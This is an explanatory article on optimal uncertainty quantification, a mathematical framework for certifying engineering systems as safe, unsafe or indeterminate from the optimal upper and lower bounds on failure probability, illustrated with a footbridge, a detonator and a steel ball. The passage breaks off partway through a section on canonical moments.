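# Optimal uncertainty quantification: classifying systems as safe, unsafe or indeterminate when inputs are novel

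## What does it take to certify that a system is safe?

Optimal uncertainty quantification is a mathematical framework for certification, the engineering term for deciding whether a system is safe to use. It applies when nobody knows exactly how the system behaves or what conditions it will meet. The framework calculates the highest and lowest probabilities of failure consistent with what is known, and the decision is based on those two numbers. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory set it out in 2010. It is part of uncertainty quantification, the wider field of putting numbers on what engineers do not know about a physical system or a computer model of one.

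### The certification problem

How far a footbridge sags at the middle of its span on a given day depends on the number of people on the deck, the wind and the temperature of the steel. X denotes these inputs together. The response function, G, maps X to the sag in millimetres, G(X). The input distribution, P, describes how often each combination of inputs occurs.

Now suppose the bearings work loose once the deck sags by 60 mm. Every sag of 60 mm or more lies in the failure region, and 60 mm is the threshold, a. The owner cannot promise that such a sag will never happen, so the owner chooses a tolerance, ε, which is the greatest failure probability they will accept. To certify the bridge is to show that

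P[G(X) ≥ a] ≤ ε.

This means that, on a day drawn at random from those the bridge will actually face, the probability that the sag reaches 60 mm is at most ε. Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues state the problem in this form in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (first circulated in 2010; the copy now online is dated 2018). Their examples of failure are an aircraft crash, the failure of a weapons system and an average surface temperature on Earth that is too high. A single threshold is used here for convenience, but the failure region can be any set of outcomes, including low ones, as with a pump that must deliver a minimum flow.

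### Tolerances in practice

The tolerances that Owhadi and colleagues collected from different industries are nowhere near each other.

| Field | Event | Greatest accepted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Catastrophic event, per flight hour | 10⁻⁹ |
| US environmental law | Extra lifetime chance of cancer from lifetime exposure to a substance | 10⁻⁶ |
| Surface mining | Collapse of a soil embankment | 0.05 |
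| Nuclear power plants | Failure in seismic design | 0 |

Structural engineering uses a formula instead of a fixed number for the maximum permissible probability of failure. The limit is 10⁻⁴ × K × (design life in years) ÷ (number of people at risk), where K is 0.005 per year for dams and other places of public safety, 0.05 for homes, offices and factories, 0.5 for bridges, and 5 for towers, masts and offshore structures. With a design life of 100 years and 50 people at risk, the limit is one in 10,000 for a footbridge and one in a million for a dam.

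The aviation figure applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the whole aeroplane. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall goal is less than one accident in ten million flight hours, and each of the roughly 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft is allotted a hundredth of that risk. Current guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also applies the figure to each condition separately. The probability should be "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, though a calculated value up to three times higher can still pass. The regulator treats the number as a guideline. A calculation alone is generally not enough for approval, and no single failure may lead to catastrophe.

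The 10⁻⁶ figure for cancer risk is even less firmly established. Owhadi and colleagues cite a critic who found no sound scientific, social or economic basis for using it as a clean-up goal at hazardous waste sites. US regulators have not kept to it either. According to a National Academies report, their past decisions accepted risks from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, with an estimated 3 × 10⁻³ for emissions from zinc-oxide plants. They accepted high individual risks where so few people were exposed that the expected number of extra cancers in the whole population was insignificant.

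So ε is a social choice, based in good part on convention. Optimal uncertainty quantification takes ε as given and addresses the other side of the inequality, the probability of failure.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

P[G(X) ≥ a] involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. The crowd on the footbridge varies from day to day, and no amount of study will change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The engineer does not know how often crowds exceed 400 people or how the deck behaves when they do, but more counting or testing could reduce this uncertainty.

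If the engineer knew both G and P exactly, the failure probability would be a single number, though computing it might take a lot of machine time. In most real applications the engineer knows neither exactly, so many different failure probabilities fit the same evidence.

A record without failures may not be enough to certify that a system is safe. Suppose a bridge's sag may reach 60 mm on at most one busy day in 10,000, and a steward watches it on 200 busy days without seeing this happen. We would expect that record from a safe bridge, but if the true rate were one day in 100, a hundred times too high, we would still see the same record about 13% of the time.

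When the input distribution is unknown, the usual approach is to assume a convenient shape for it. This is dangerous for rare failures, because their probability depends on the far tail of the distribution, where there are hardly any data. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), a review by the JASON group of scientific advisers to the US government, illustrates this with a petrol engine. The fuel in a cylinder ignites only if the spark carries a certain minimum energy. If the designed energy exceeds that minimum by three times the typical scatter, and the scatter follows a bell curve, the engine fires more than 99.8% of the time. If the scatter instead follows a Lorentzian curve, which also has a single central peak but much fatter tails, the spark falls short about 10% of the time, taking the curve's half-width as the typical scatter.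 An engineer who has measured a few dozen sparks may be unable to tell which curve is right.

Expert judgement does not reliably establish that a system is safe. NASA once put the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at one in 100,000. After two crashes, the record suggested a chance between one in 100 and one in 50. Eardley and colleagues add that the experts knew the risks existed and chose to ignore them.

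Owhadi and colleagues deal with epistemic uncertainty by considering every pair of response function and input distribution consistent with physical laws, test data and expert opinion, instead of choosing one. They then ask what is true of all these pairs.

### Inputs unlike those tested

Novel inputs are inputs in operation that differ from the test inputs, either in how often they occur or in kind. Machine-learning researchers call them out-of-distribution. Owhadi and colleagues use the term "extrapolation problem" for cases where engineers can take data only in a different regime from the one where they will deploy the system. This is common and sometimes unavoidable. *Rigorous Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification and Certification through Concentration-of-Measure Inequalities* (Lucas, Owhadi and Ortiz, 2008) gives the examples of large space structures and fusion reactors,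 which operate under conditions that no laboratory can reproduce directly.

Past results can be misleading even when they are all correct. Suppose the footbridge never reaches its limit on ordinary days, but does so on one match day in 100, when a crowd comes out of a nearby stadium. In the year of the tests, one day in 100 was a match day, so the failure probability was one in 10,000, just within the tolerance. Then a second team moves into the stadium, and one day in five is a match day. The failure probability rises to one in 500, twenty times the tolerance, though the bridge itself hasn't changed. Ten more years of data from before the second team arrived would only have given a more precise estimate of the old failure probability.

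In that case the old records contain some match days, and an analyst who knew the new fixture list could give them more weight. But if no crowd marching in step crossed during the tests, there are no records of one to reweight, and any statement about such a crowd has to rest on an assumption about G outside the tested range.

### Origins in weapons certification

The method grew out of an extreme case of this problem. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, but the directors of its three weapons laboratories must still report in writing each year whether the stockpile is safe and reliable. In 2001 the laboratories began using a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties to help with that assessment. Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore and Ray Juzaitis of Los Alamos set out a common version in a 2003 white paper, *National Certification Methodology for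 the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*.

A National Academies committee that evaluated the framework for Congress uses a detonator to explain it. The detonator needs 100 volts to work, give or take 5, and the firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin, M, is the 50-volt difference between the nominal values. The uncertainty, U, is 10 plus 5, or 15 volts. The ratio M/U is 3.3, and engineers have more confidence the further it is above 1.

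This is sensible enough for a detonator, but it is much harder to say what the ratio means for a whole warhead. The committee warned that simply adding up the uncertainties may not be valid in a more complex system. People also defined the terms differently. Eardley and colleagues subtract the uncertainty before they call anything a margin, which gives 35 volts and a ratio of 2.3 for the same detonator. They found in 2004 that managers, designers and statisticians had differing views of what the framework was, and only some saw statistical analysis as fundamental to it. The test record could not settle much, because although the country had carried out about 1,000 underground tests, often only a few bore on a given function of a given weapon type, and the instruments recorded mostly overall quantities such as yield. The warheads were also changing, and the agency in charge of the stockpile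 worried that small changes from each refurbishment would add up until the weapons were far from the designs in the test record. Such changes alter the response function rather than the inputs, but they undermine old test results in much the same way.

In 2008, Lucas and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology started from this framework but criticized how it was used. They said its users often left M and U without a rigorous definition, combined uncertainties by ad hoc rules, and had no clear link between the ratio and the probability of failure. Testing alone was no alternative, because by their count it would take about 3.5 million tests to certify a system to a tolerance of one in 1,000.

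Their remedy was the concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how probable it is for a quantity that depends on several independent inputs to stray far from its average. The idea behind it is that when many inputs each have only a small influence, they rarely all push the same way, so the result stays nearly constant. Lucas and colleagues used a version due to the mathematician Colin McDiarmid, and with it they could define both terms exactly. M is the average performance minus the threshold for safe operation. To get U, hold every input but one fixed, move that one across its whole range, and record the largest change in performance that this can ever produce. Do the same for each input, square the results, add them up and take the square root. The theorem then gives

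failure probability ≤ exp(−2M²/U²).

An M/U ratio of 1.07 guarantees a failure probability of at most one in ten, a ratio of 1.86 at most one in 1,000, and a ratio of 2.63 at most one in a million. To use these bounds, the engineer needs to know the average performance, the range of each input and that the inputs are independent, but not how the inputs are distributed. This is a large advantage because the distribution is usually unknown.

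The guarantee can be far too cautious, as it is for the detonator. Suppose performance is the voltage supplied minus the voltage required, with an average of 50 volts, and the two voltages vary independently. The supply can vary over a range of 20 volts and the requirement over a range of 10, so U is the square root of 20² + 10², about 22.4 volts. The formula then puts the failure probability at no more than one in 22,000. But the detonator cannot fail, because it never needs more than 105 volts and the supply never drops below 140. The inequality is correct, but it leaves out most of what the engineer knows.

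Lucas and colleagues had identified finding tight bounds as the essential difficulty. Owhadi and Ortiz returned to this problem in 2010 with Clint Scovel, Tim Sullivan and Mike McKerns. Their paper, which *SIAM Review* published in 2013, gave optimal uncertainty quantification its name. They start from the available information and compute the tightest bounds that follow from it, rather than looking for a theorem whose conditions happen to match that information. They then use the bounds to classify the system as safe, unsafe or indeterminate. They called their framework "an opening gambit" and compared the state of their field to that of probability theory before Andrey Kolmogorov gave it rigorous foundations in the 1930s.

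## How are the verdicts safe, unsafe and indeterminate reached?

The hard part of optimal uncertainty quantification is deciding which possibilities the evidence leaves open and searching through them, since there are usually infinitely many. Comparing the resulting lowest and highest failure probabilities with the tolerance is easy.

### Scenarios and the information set

A scenario is a pair (f, μ), where f is a response function the system might have and μ is an input distribution it might face. The true pair, (G, P), is one of the scenarios, but the analyst does not know which.

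For the footbridge, one scenario might pair a stiff deck with heavy crowds, and another a soft deck with light crowds. Both can give an average sag of 12 mm, so we cannot distinguish them from a record of the average. But the sag might reach 60 mm far more often in one than in the other. Scenarios have to be pairs because the failure probability depends on both parts.

The information set, A, consists of all scenarios consistent with what the analyst knows or assumes. Each piece of information rules out the scenarios that contradict it. For example, "the average sag is 12 mm" rules out every scenario with a different average and keeps all the rest, however odd they look. The analyst does not pick out a typical scenario or give some more weight than others. Jin and Sun (2025), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains*, describe the scenarios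 in the set as equally plausible, but the method does not require this, because its calculation does not use plausibilities. It does require the true scenario to be in A. If a false assumption excludes it, the guarantees no longer hold.

### Two bounds and a rule

Write μ[f fails] for the failure probability in the scenario (f, μ). The optimal bounds are

L(A) = infimum of μ[f fails] over all (f, μ) in A,

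U(A) = supremum of μ[f fails] over all (f, μ) in A.

The infimum is the lowest value or, if there is no lowest, the value that scenarios approach from above without reaching. The supremum is the highest value or, if there is no highest, the value that scenarios approach from below without reaching. Because the true pair is in A, the true failure probability is at least L(A) and at most U(A), and the verdict depends on where the tolerance falls relative to these bounds.

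| Condition | Verdict | Term in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| U(A) ≤ ε | Safe | Certify |
| L(A) > ε | Unsafe | De-certify |
| L(A) ≤ ε < U(A) | Indeterminate | Cannot decide |

In *Towards Machine Wald*, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) describe a system as safe if, given the information in A, it is safe even in the worst case, and as unsafe if it is unsafe even in the best case.

### Balancing a seesaw

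Suppose the deck of the footbridge cannot sag by more than 120 mm, and let Y be the sag as a fraction of that maximum. Y lies between 0 and 1, and failure means Y ≥ 0.5 because the bearings work loose at 60 mm. The tolerance is 0.15, which is too high for a real bridge but keeps the arithmetic easy. To simplify further, we consider only the distribution of Y that f and μ produce together.

If the analyst knows nothing else, A contains a bridge that never sags and a bridge that sags by 120 mm every day. L(A) is 0 and U(A) is 1, so the verdict is indeterminate.

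Suppose the analyst also knows that the average of Y is 0.05, or 6 mm. Owhadi and colleagues present the search for U(A) as a seesaw puzzle. The plank runs from 0 to 1 and pivots at the average. You have a pound of play-dough, representing the total probability of 1, and must put as much of it as possible at or beyond 0.5 while keeping the seesaw balanced.

Dough on the right tips the plank more the further out it sits, so the dough in the failure region should go as far in as the rules allow, at exactly 0.5. The counterweight should go as far out as possible on the left, at 0, where each gram balances the most. If p is the share of the dough at 0.5, balance requires

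p × (0.5 − 0.05) = (1 − p) × 0.05,

which gives p = 0.10. In this scenario the bridge does not sag at all on 90% of days and sags by exactly 60 mm on the other 10%. U(A) is therefore 0.10, which is below the tolerance, and the verdict is safe.

For any threshold a and any average m below it, the same steps give U(A) = m/a. This is Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability theory. No distribution with average m can give a higher probability of failure. If failure days make up a share p of all days, they contribute at least p × a to the average, and the other days cannot contribute less than zero. So p × a is at most m, and p is at most m/a. Abhishek, Maheshwari and Gujar (2019) write out the same proof with integrals in *Introduction to Concentration Inequalities*.

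Owhadi and Scovel trace such problems to the 19th-century mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, who asked for the tightest bounds on the weight of one segment of a rod, given the rod's length, total weight, centre of gravity and moment of inertia. His student Andrey Markov supplied the proof. Owhadi and colleagues see their framework as extending this procedure to information sets too complicated for a neat formula, where a computer has to find the bounds.

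If the average rises to 0.1, or 12 mm, the formula gives U(A) = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which is above the tolerance. L(A) is 0 because all the dough can sit on the pivot, which means the bridge sags by 12 mm every day and never fails. The tolerance lies between the two bounds, so the verdict is indeterminate.

With an average of 0.6, or 72 mm, the pivot itself is in the failure region, and the puzzle is to keep as much dough as possible out of that region. The dough on the left should now sit as close to the pivot as it can, just short of 0.5, with the counterweight as far out as possible, at 1. If q is the share at 1, balance requires

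q × (1 − 0.6) = (1 − q) × (0.6 − 0.5),

which gives q = 0.2. L(A) is 0.2, above the tolerance, and the verdict is unsafe. The general formula is (m − a)/(1 − a). It follows from what Abhishek and colleagues call the reverse Markov inequality, which they obtain by applying Markov's inequality to the distance between Y and its maximum.

### Why no other rule does better

Owhadi and colleagues count a verdict as an error in three cases:

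- The verdict is "safe", but A contains an unsafe scenario.
- The verdict is "unsafe", but A contains a safe scenario.
- The verdict is "indeterminate", but the scenarios in A are all safe or all unsafe.

This is stricter than requiring the verdict to be true. An inspector who calls a bridge safe on a hunch has still made an error if the information didn't rule out an unsafe scenario, even if the bridge turns out to be safe.

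Proposition 2.1 of their paper shows that the rule avoids all three errors, apart from one borderline case. If U(A) ≤ ε, no scenario has a failure probability above ε, so "safe" is the only correct verdict. If L(A) > ε, every scenario has a failure probability above ε, so only "unsafe" is correct. The remaining case is L(A) < ε < U(A). Some scenario must then have a failure probability above ε, because otherwise ε would be an upper bound smaller than U(A), which is the smallest upper bound. By the same reasoning, some scenario must have a failure probability below ε. A therefore contains both safe and unsafe scenarios, so only "indeterminate" is correct.

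A rival rule can therefore only agree with this one or make an error. For example, it might declare the bridge with the 12 mm average safe. But a second bridge could have the same average and sag by 60 mm on one day in five. The information about the two bridges is identical, so the rival rule must also declare the second one safe, which would be an error.

The rival rule might still be right most of the time if bridges like the second one are rare, but A contains no information about how rare they are. In the talk *Optimal Distributionally Robust Uncertainty Quantification* (Sullivan, 2017), Tim Sullivan, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, recommends "healthy conservatism" when nobody knows which possibilities are more likely, particularly if a wrong estimate would have very serious consequences.

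When L(A) = ε, the system is safe if U(A) also equals ε. If U(A) is larger, the correct verdict depends on whether any scenario reaches L(A). With the 72 mm average, none does. A sag of exactly 60 mm counts as a failure, so the dough on the left has to stay below 0.5, and the share in the failure region stays slightly above 0.2. (With the dough at 0.499, it is 0.2016.) If the tolerance were 0.2, every scenario would exceed it, and the correct verdict would be unsafe. With the 12 mm average and a tolerance of zero, the bridge that sags by 12 mm every day does reach L(A) = 0. The correct verdict is then indeterminate, because some scenarios are safe and others are unsafe.

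Analysts often don't know whether such a scenario exists, so Owhadi and colleagues, like Jin and Sun, classify every borderline case as indeterminate. This convention can label a system indeterminate when "unsafe" would be justified, but it never produces an unjustified "safe". Borderline cases are most common when the tolerance is zero, as in the seismic design of nuclear power plants, because many information sets have a lower bound of exactly zero.

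### What "indeterminate" describes

Every bridge is either safe or unsafe, since its failure probability either exceeds the tolerance ε or does not. "Indeterminate" means that the available information is not enough to tell which. One engineer can therefore correctly call a bridge indeterminate while another, who has measured more, correctly calls it safe or unsafe. But if one finds it safe and the other finds it unsafe, at least one started from a false information set, because the true failure probability cannot be on both sides of ε.

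An indeterminate verdict also leaves open what to do with the bridge. Owhadi and colleagues say that "cannot decide" could just as well be "do not decide", since an authority is free to treat a system as unsafe for lack of information. A cautious owner might close an indeterminate bridge for that reason, even though the analysis has not shown that it fails too often.

### What "optimal" means

U(A) is the optimal upper bound because, for any smaller number, some scenario in A has a failure probability above it. Likewise, L(A) is the optimal lower bound because, for any larger number, some scenario in A has a failure probability below it. Sullivan explains that a wider interval would be needlessly pessimistic, and a narrower one would ignore a scenario that could be the true one.

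McDiarmid's inequality gives a valid but not optimal bound of one in 22,000 for the detonator. If the information set includes both voltage ranges, the optimal bound, U(A), is 0. With a tolerance of one in a million, the detonator can therefore be certified as safe using the optimal bound but not using McDiarmid's.

An optimal bound can still be far from the true failure probability. Owhadi and colleagues calculated bounds for a steel ball fired at a steel plate, where failure means that the ball does not go through. They took the response function as known and otherwise assumed only that plate thickness, impact angle and speed were independent and within known ranges, and that the average hole area was between 5.5 and 7.5 mm². The optimal upper bound on the failure probability was 37.9%. When they assumed instead that all three inputs were spread evenly over their ranges, which the earlier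 assumptions also allow, the failure probability was 3.8%.

*Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* attributes such gaps to information that excludes too little, not to slack in the method. With hindsight, anyone could construct an information set that gives a bound of about 4%, but only by using knowledge the analyst doesn't have. The paper also blames much confusion on people who call a bound "tight" or "sharp" without saying what information it is based on.

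### What more information can do

New information removes scenarios from A and never adds any. The highest failure probability among those that remain cannot be above the old maximum, and the lowest cannot be below the old minimum. If A′ is the smaller set, then

L(A) ≤ L(A′) ≤ P[G fails] ≤ U(A′) ≤ U(A).

For the steel ball, fixing the median speed at the middle of its range lowered the upper bound from 37.9% to 30.0%.

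For the footbridge with the 12 mm average, knowing how much the sag varies would help. Roos, Brekelmans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making*, derived the optimal bounds for a quantity with a known range, mean and mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the mean. Suppose the mean absolute deviation of Y is 0.08, or 9.6 mm. Deviations above and below the mean balance, so those above it contribute half of this, 0.04. On a failure day, Y is at least 0.4 above its mean. The share of failure days is therefore at most 0.04/0.4 = 0.10, and the verdict changes from indeterminate to safe. The scenario behind the old bound, with a sag of 60 mm on one day in five and none on the others, is no longer possible because its mean absolute deviation is 0.16, not 0.08.

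A very large deviation would also help, but only if the analyst knows it exactly. The largest possible deviation with this mean is 0.18, and only one distribution has it: no sag on 90% of days and the full 120 mm on the other 10%. Both bounds are then 0.10, and the verdict is again safe. If the analyst knows only that the deviation is at most 0.18, the set again includes the one-in-five scenario, U(A) is 0.2 and the verdict is indeterminate.

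Some information does not change the upper bound. If the analyst learns that the deck can sag by at most 100 mm instead of 120 mm, the bound for the 12 mm average stays at 0.2, because the worst scenario never goes beyond 60 mm. The lower end of the range matters much more. Suppose the analyst doesn't know that the sag cannot be negative, and knows only that its largest and smallest values differ by at most 120 mm. The worst scenario can then balance sags of 60 mm with values of −60 mm, and the upper bound U(A) rises to 0.6. Owhadi and colleagues use an information set of this kind to point out that, once the average and the spread are known, an analyst can calculate the bounds without evaluating G again, however hard G is to evaluate.

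The bound depends on the bridge having two very different kinds of day, as a footbridge next to a stadium may well have. The exact sags on those days hardly matter. If the sag is spread evenly over 60 to 62 mm on the bad days and 0 to 1 mm on the rest, a bridge with the same average still fails on 19% of days. This answers the common objection that the worst scenarios are unrealistic because no real bridge sags by exactly 60 mm on some days and not at all on the rest. Roos and colleagues report the same criticism of Chebyshev's inequality, whose worst case also puts all the probability on two values.

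An analyst who is confident that a bridge has no such pattern can add that assumption to the information set. If larger sags are always rarer than smaller ones, U(A) for the 12 mm average falls from 0.2 to 0.10, and the bridge is safe. The assumption could easily be false for the bridge next to the stadium, and the analyst would then have no grounds for calling that bridge safe.

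## How can the worst distribution be found by computer?

The seesaw puzzle was easy because a single number, the sag, represented everything else. Most real systems have several inputs that act together. For these, optimal uncertainty quantification requires searching every possible distribution of every input, and every possible response function too if nobody knows the true one. There are infinitely many of both, so no computer can try them all. Owhadi and colleagues made the method usable by proving that, for a large class of information sets, a search can consider only a few very simple distributions and still find the right bounds.

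### From infinitely many distributions to a few points

The footbridge with an average sag of 12 mm could sag by 0 mm on 65% of days, 24 mm on 25% and 60 mm on 10%. It would then fail on the 10% of days when it sags by 60 mm. If three-fifths of the 24 mm days became days with no sag and the other two-fifths became 60 mm days, the average would still be 12 mm, but the bridge would fail on 20% of days. The distribution would also have two values instead of three.

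The same method works for any number of known averages. Suppose the analyst knows N averages, and a distribution puts probability on more than N + 1 values. The weights on those values must satisfy N + 1 equations, one for each known average and one because they add up to 1. There are more weights than equations, so the analyst can always shift some weight between values without breaking any equation. The failure probability changes at a steady rate during the shift, so either the shift or its reverse does not lower it. Continuing in that direction until one weight reaches zero removes a value without lowering the failure probability. Repeating this leaves at most N + 1 values, each with a point mass, meaning a probability concentrated on that single value.

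This argument covers distributions with finitely many values. For other distributions, Owhadi and colleagues rely on a 1988 theorem by the mathematician Gerhard Winkler. Sun and Liu (2022), in *A Learning-Based Optimal Uncertainty Quantification Method and Its Application to Ballistic Impact*, explain it geometrically. The distributions that satisfy the constraints form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also in the set. Its corners, the distributions that are not mixtures of any others, have at most N + 1 point masses. Every other distribution in the set is a mixture of corners, so its failure probability is an average of theirs and cannot exceed the highest. Linear programming works for the same reason. To find a factory's most profitable production plan, a planner only has to check the corners of the region that the available steel and labour allow.

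Independent inputs complicate this, because a mixture of two distributions with independent inputs usually has dependent ones. Owhadi and colleagues get around the problem by changing one input's distribution at a time and holding the others fixed. Their Theorem 4.1 states the result. If there are n′ constraints on the inputs taken together and nᵢ constraints on input i alone, the search needs at most

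n′ + nᵢ + 1

point masses for input i. A constraint that an average lies between two limits counts once, not twice. The theorem requires almost nothing of the response function, which can jump or bend in any way.

Suppose the footbridge has three independent inputs (crowd size, wind and temperature), its response function is known, and the analyst knows the average sag and the average crowd size. The average sag involves all three inputs, so n′ = 1. The average crowd size adds one constraint on the crowd alone. The search therefore needs three crowd sizes, two wind speeds and two temperatures. These seven positions have seven weights, but the weights for each input add up to 1, which leaves 11 unknowns and two averages to match. To find the failure probability of one candidate distribution, the computer evaluates the sag at 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Larger problems also reduce to a finite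 number of unknowns, though that number can be large. Owhadi and colleagues count 180 for an electrical tower in an earthquake.

Some kinds of information lead to corners that are not point masses. For example, if larger sags are always rarer than smaller ones, the building blocks are distributions spread evenly from zero up to some limit. When the average sag is 12 mm, the worst case has no sag on 80% of days and an even spread from 0 to 120 mm on the other 20%. Half of that spread is at or above 60 mm, which gives the bound of 0.10 from the previous section.

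### When the response function is also unknown

An analyst may not know the response function, only how much each input can change the response. The search then has to cover functions as well as distributions. Theorem 4.7 applies when every constraint on the averages concerns the response.

Once each input takes only a few values, only the function's value at each combination of them matters. The positions of the points do not affect the result, so the computer only has to fill in a table of response values and choose the weights. With n constraints and m inputs, the table has (n + 1)ᵐ entries. For two inputs and a known average response, there are four entries and one free weight per input, or six unknowns. The theorem does not apply if the analyst also knows something about an input itself, such as the average crowd size, because the positions then matter.

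Owhadi and colleagues used this result to improve on McDiarmid's inequality. They assumed the same information as before, including each input's oscillation, which is the largest change in the response that the input alone can cause. In the worst scenario, some entries of the table are exactly at the failure threshold and the rest are as far below it as the oscillations allow. Lowering the safe entries lowers the average, which leaves room for more failures. The remaining search is over which entries fail and how each input's weight is divided between its two values.

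### Why better information about one input may change nothing

For two inputs, the search has an exact answer. Let D₁ be the larger oscillation, D₂ the smaller one, and M the margin between the average response and the failure threshold. The optimal upper bound is

- 0, if M ≥ D₁ + D₂;
- (D₁ + D₂ − M)² / (4D₁D₂), if D₁ − D₂ ≤ M ≤ D₁ + D₂;
- 1 − M/D₁, if 0 ≤ M ≤ D₁ − D₂.

(A misprint in the introduction to the paper by Owhadi and colleagues reverses the first condition. Their Theorem 5.2 has it right.)

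Suppose the footbridge sags by 4.5 cm on average and fails at 6 cm, so the margin M is 1.5 cm. The crowd can change the sag by up to D₁ = 3 cm, and the temperature can change it by up to D₂ = 1 cm. McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability of failure by exp(−2 × 1.5² / (3² + 1²)), or about 0.64. Because M is smaller than D₁ − D₂ = 2 cm, the optimal bound is 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5, and D₂ does not appear in it.

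| Crowd, D₁ (cm) | Temperature, D₂ (cm) | McDiarmid's bound | Optimal bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0 |

If an engineer eliminated the effect of temperature, the optimal bound would stay at 0.50. In the worst scenario, the deck sags by 6 cm on half of all days and by 3 cm on the other half, depending only on the crowd. The information allows this scenario because D₂ only limits how large the effect of temperature can be, so lowering that limit from 1 cm to zero doesn't rule it out. McDiarmid's bound does fall, from 0.64 to 0.61, but only because it was too high to begin with.

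When the two oscillations are closer in size, the worst scenario depends on both inputs. With D₁ = 2 and D₂ = 1, the crowd is heavy on 37.5% of days and the deck is warm on 75%. The bridge fails only when both happen together, which is on 28% of days. Reducing D₂ now lowers the bound, but only until D₂ reaches 0.5. Below that, the bound stays at 0.25.

Owhadi and colleagues call this the non-propagation of uncertainties, in contrast with ordinary sensitivity analysis, where uncertainty about an input carries through to the output. The bound doesn't depend on temperature, even though the bridge's true failure probability may well do so, because the analyst knows too little about the response function to rule out a bridge whose sag is unaffected by temperature. An experiment showing that heat always adds at least 5 mm to the sag would rule this out, but one showing that heat never adds more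 than 5 mm would not. The same thing happens with the steel ball fired at a plate. If only the oscillations of the response are known, the optimal bound is 43.7%, against 66.4% from McDiarmid's inequality, and it would be the same if the impact angle had no effect.

The gap between the two inequalities can be much wider when failures are rare. For ten independent inputs that can each change the response by 1, with a margin of 9, McDiarmid's inequality limits the failure probability to about one in 11 million, while the optimal bound is one in 10 billion. In the worst scenario, each input takes its bad value one time in ten, and the system fails only if all ten do so at once.

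Owhadi and colleagues found exact formulas for up to three inputs, and for more inputs when the margin is large enough. The remaining cases have to be solved by computer, but the number of ways to choose the failing entries grows from 65,536 for four inputs to more than four billion for five. They conjecture that it is enough to check systems that fail when at least some number q of the inputs take their bad values, which would leave only m cases for m inputs.

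### Searching by trial and error

If the response function is known, the worst distribution depends on the function's shape, and there is usually no formula for it. The failure probability of a candidate distribution is the total weight of the combinations of point masses that fail. Moving a point mass slightly doesn't change this total unless a combination crosses into the failure region, which makes the total jump. Standard optimisation methods follow a function's slope uphill, but here the slope is zero almost everywhere.

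Owhadi and colleagues therefore used differential evolution, an algorithm that doesn't need slopes. It keeps a population of candidates, each a full list of positions and weights. To create a new candidate, it adds a fraction of the difference between two existing candidates to a third, then mixes the result with a fourth. The new candidate replaces the fourth if it scores better. Jin and Sun keep 20 to 50 candidates for every unknown and set a limit of 100 to 200 rounds. A problem with nine unknowns could then take between 18,000 and 90,000 trials.

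Most randomly generated candidates violate the constraints because their averages are wrong. Owhadi and colleagues used a Python toolbox called mystic, which deals with this by nesting one search inside another. The inner loop adjusts each candidate until it satisfies the constraints to within a tolerance, and only then does the outer loop calculate its failure probability. This avoids evaluating a response function that takes a lot of computation on impossible scenarios. Owhadi and colleagues say that other algorithms could replace differential evolution in the outer loop and cut the number of evaluations about tenfold.

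The search can also show that the worst distribution needs fewer point masses than the theorem allows. For the steel ball, with the response function known, Theorem 4.1 allows two point masses for each input. The optimum found with mystic used two plate thicknesses but only one angle and one speed. When the search allowed five values for each input, it took longer but settled on the same kind of answer. When no reduction theorem is available, the authors suggest allowing a certain number of point masses and increasing it only if the best answer uses all of them. This is a rule of thumb, because a search can also get stuck on an answer with too few points.

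### What a missed maximum does to the verdict

Theorem 4.1 proves that the reduced problem has the same answer as the original one, but not that a computer will find it. Owhadi and colleagues had no theorem showing that their search converges, and they used a special equals sign for numbers that come from an algorithm, such as the steel ball's 37.9%.

Every candidate is a scenario that the information allows, so its failure probability cannot exceed U(A). A search that stops at a lower peak therefore gives an upper bound that is too low. If the search gives 0.08 when U(A) is 0.2 and the tolerance is 0.1, the analyst will declare the system safe when the information does not justify it. A search for L(A) can instead give a minimum that is too high, which can lead the analyst to declare the system unsafe without justification.

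This problem affects an indeterminate verdict much less. That verdict requires only one safe scenario and one unsafe scenario, so once the computer has found both, nothing it has missed can change the result. A "safe" verdict, by contrast, has to hold for every scenario in the set, including those the computer never tried.

Stenger, Gamboa and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification of a risk measurement from a thermal-hydraulic code*, found such a case in a simulated loss of coolant in a nuclear reactor. They wanted the highest possible value of the temperature that the fuel cladding stays below in a given share of accidents. With the same solver, mystic found a lower worst-case temperature than their own method did. Both methods had the same information, so an engineer relying on the mystic result would have set the safety margin too small. They explain that mystic's repair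 step can push points outside their permitted range, which forces it to reject the candidate and leaves parts of the set unexplored. The comparison comes from the developers of the rival method, but a higher value from an allowed scenario is enough to show that the lower one was not the maximum.

### Removing the constraints

Stenger and colleagues' technique describes each distribution by its canonical moments, which makes it impossible to violate the constraints. An ordinary moment is the average of a power of the input, such as its square. Once the lower moments are known, the next one must lie within a certain range, and the canonical moment is its position in that range on a scale from 0 to 1.

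Let Y again be the footbridge's sag as a fraction of its 120 mm maximum, with an average of 0.1. The average of Y² is lowest, at 0.01, if the sag is the same every day, and highest, at 0.1, if the bridge always sags either fully or not at all. In the worst scenario, with Y = 0.5 on one day in five, the average of Y² is 0.05. This is 44% of the way from the lowest value to the highest, so the second canonical moment is 0.44.

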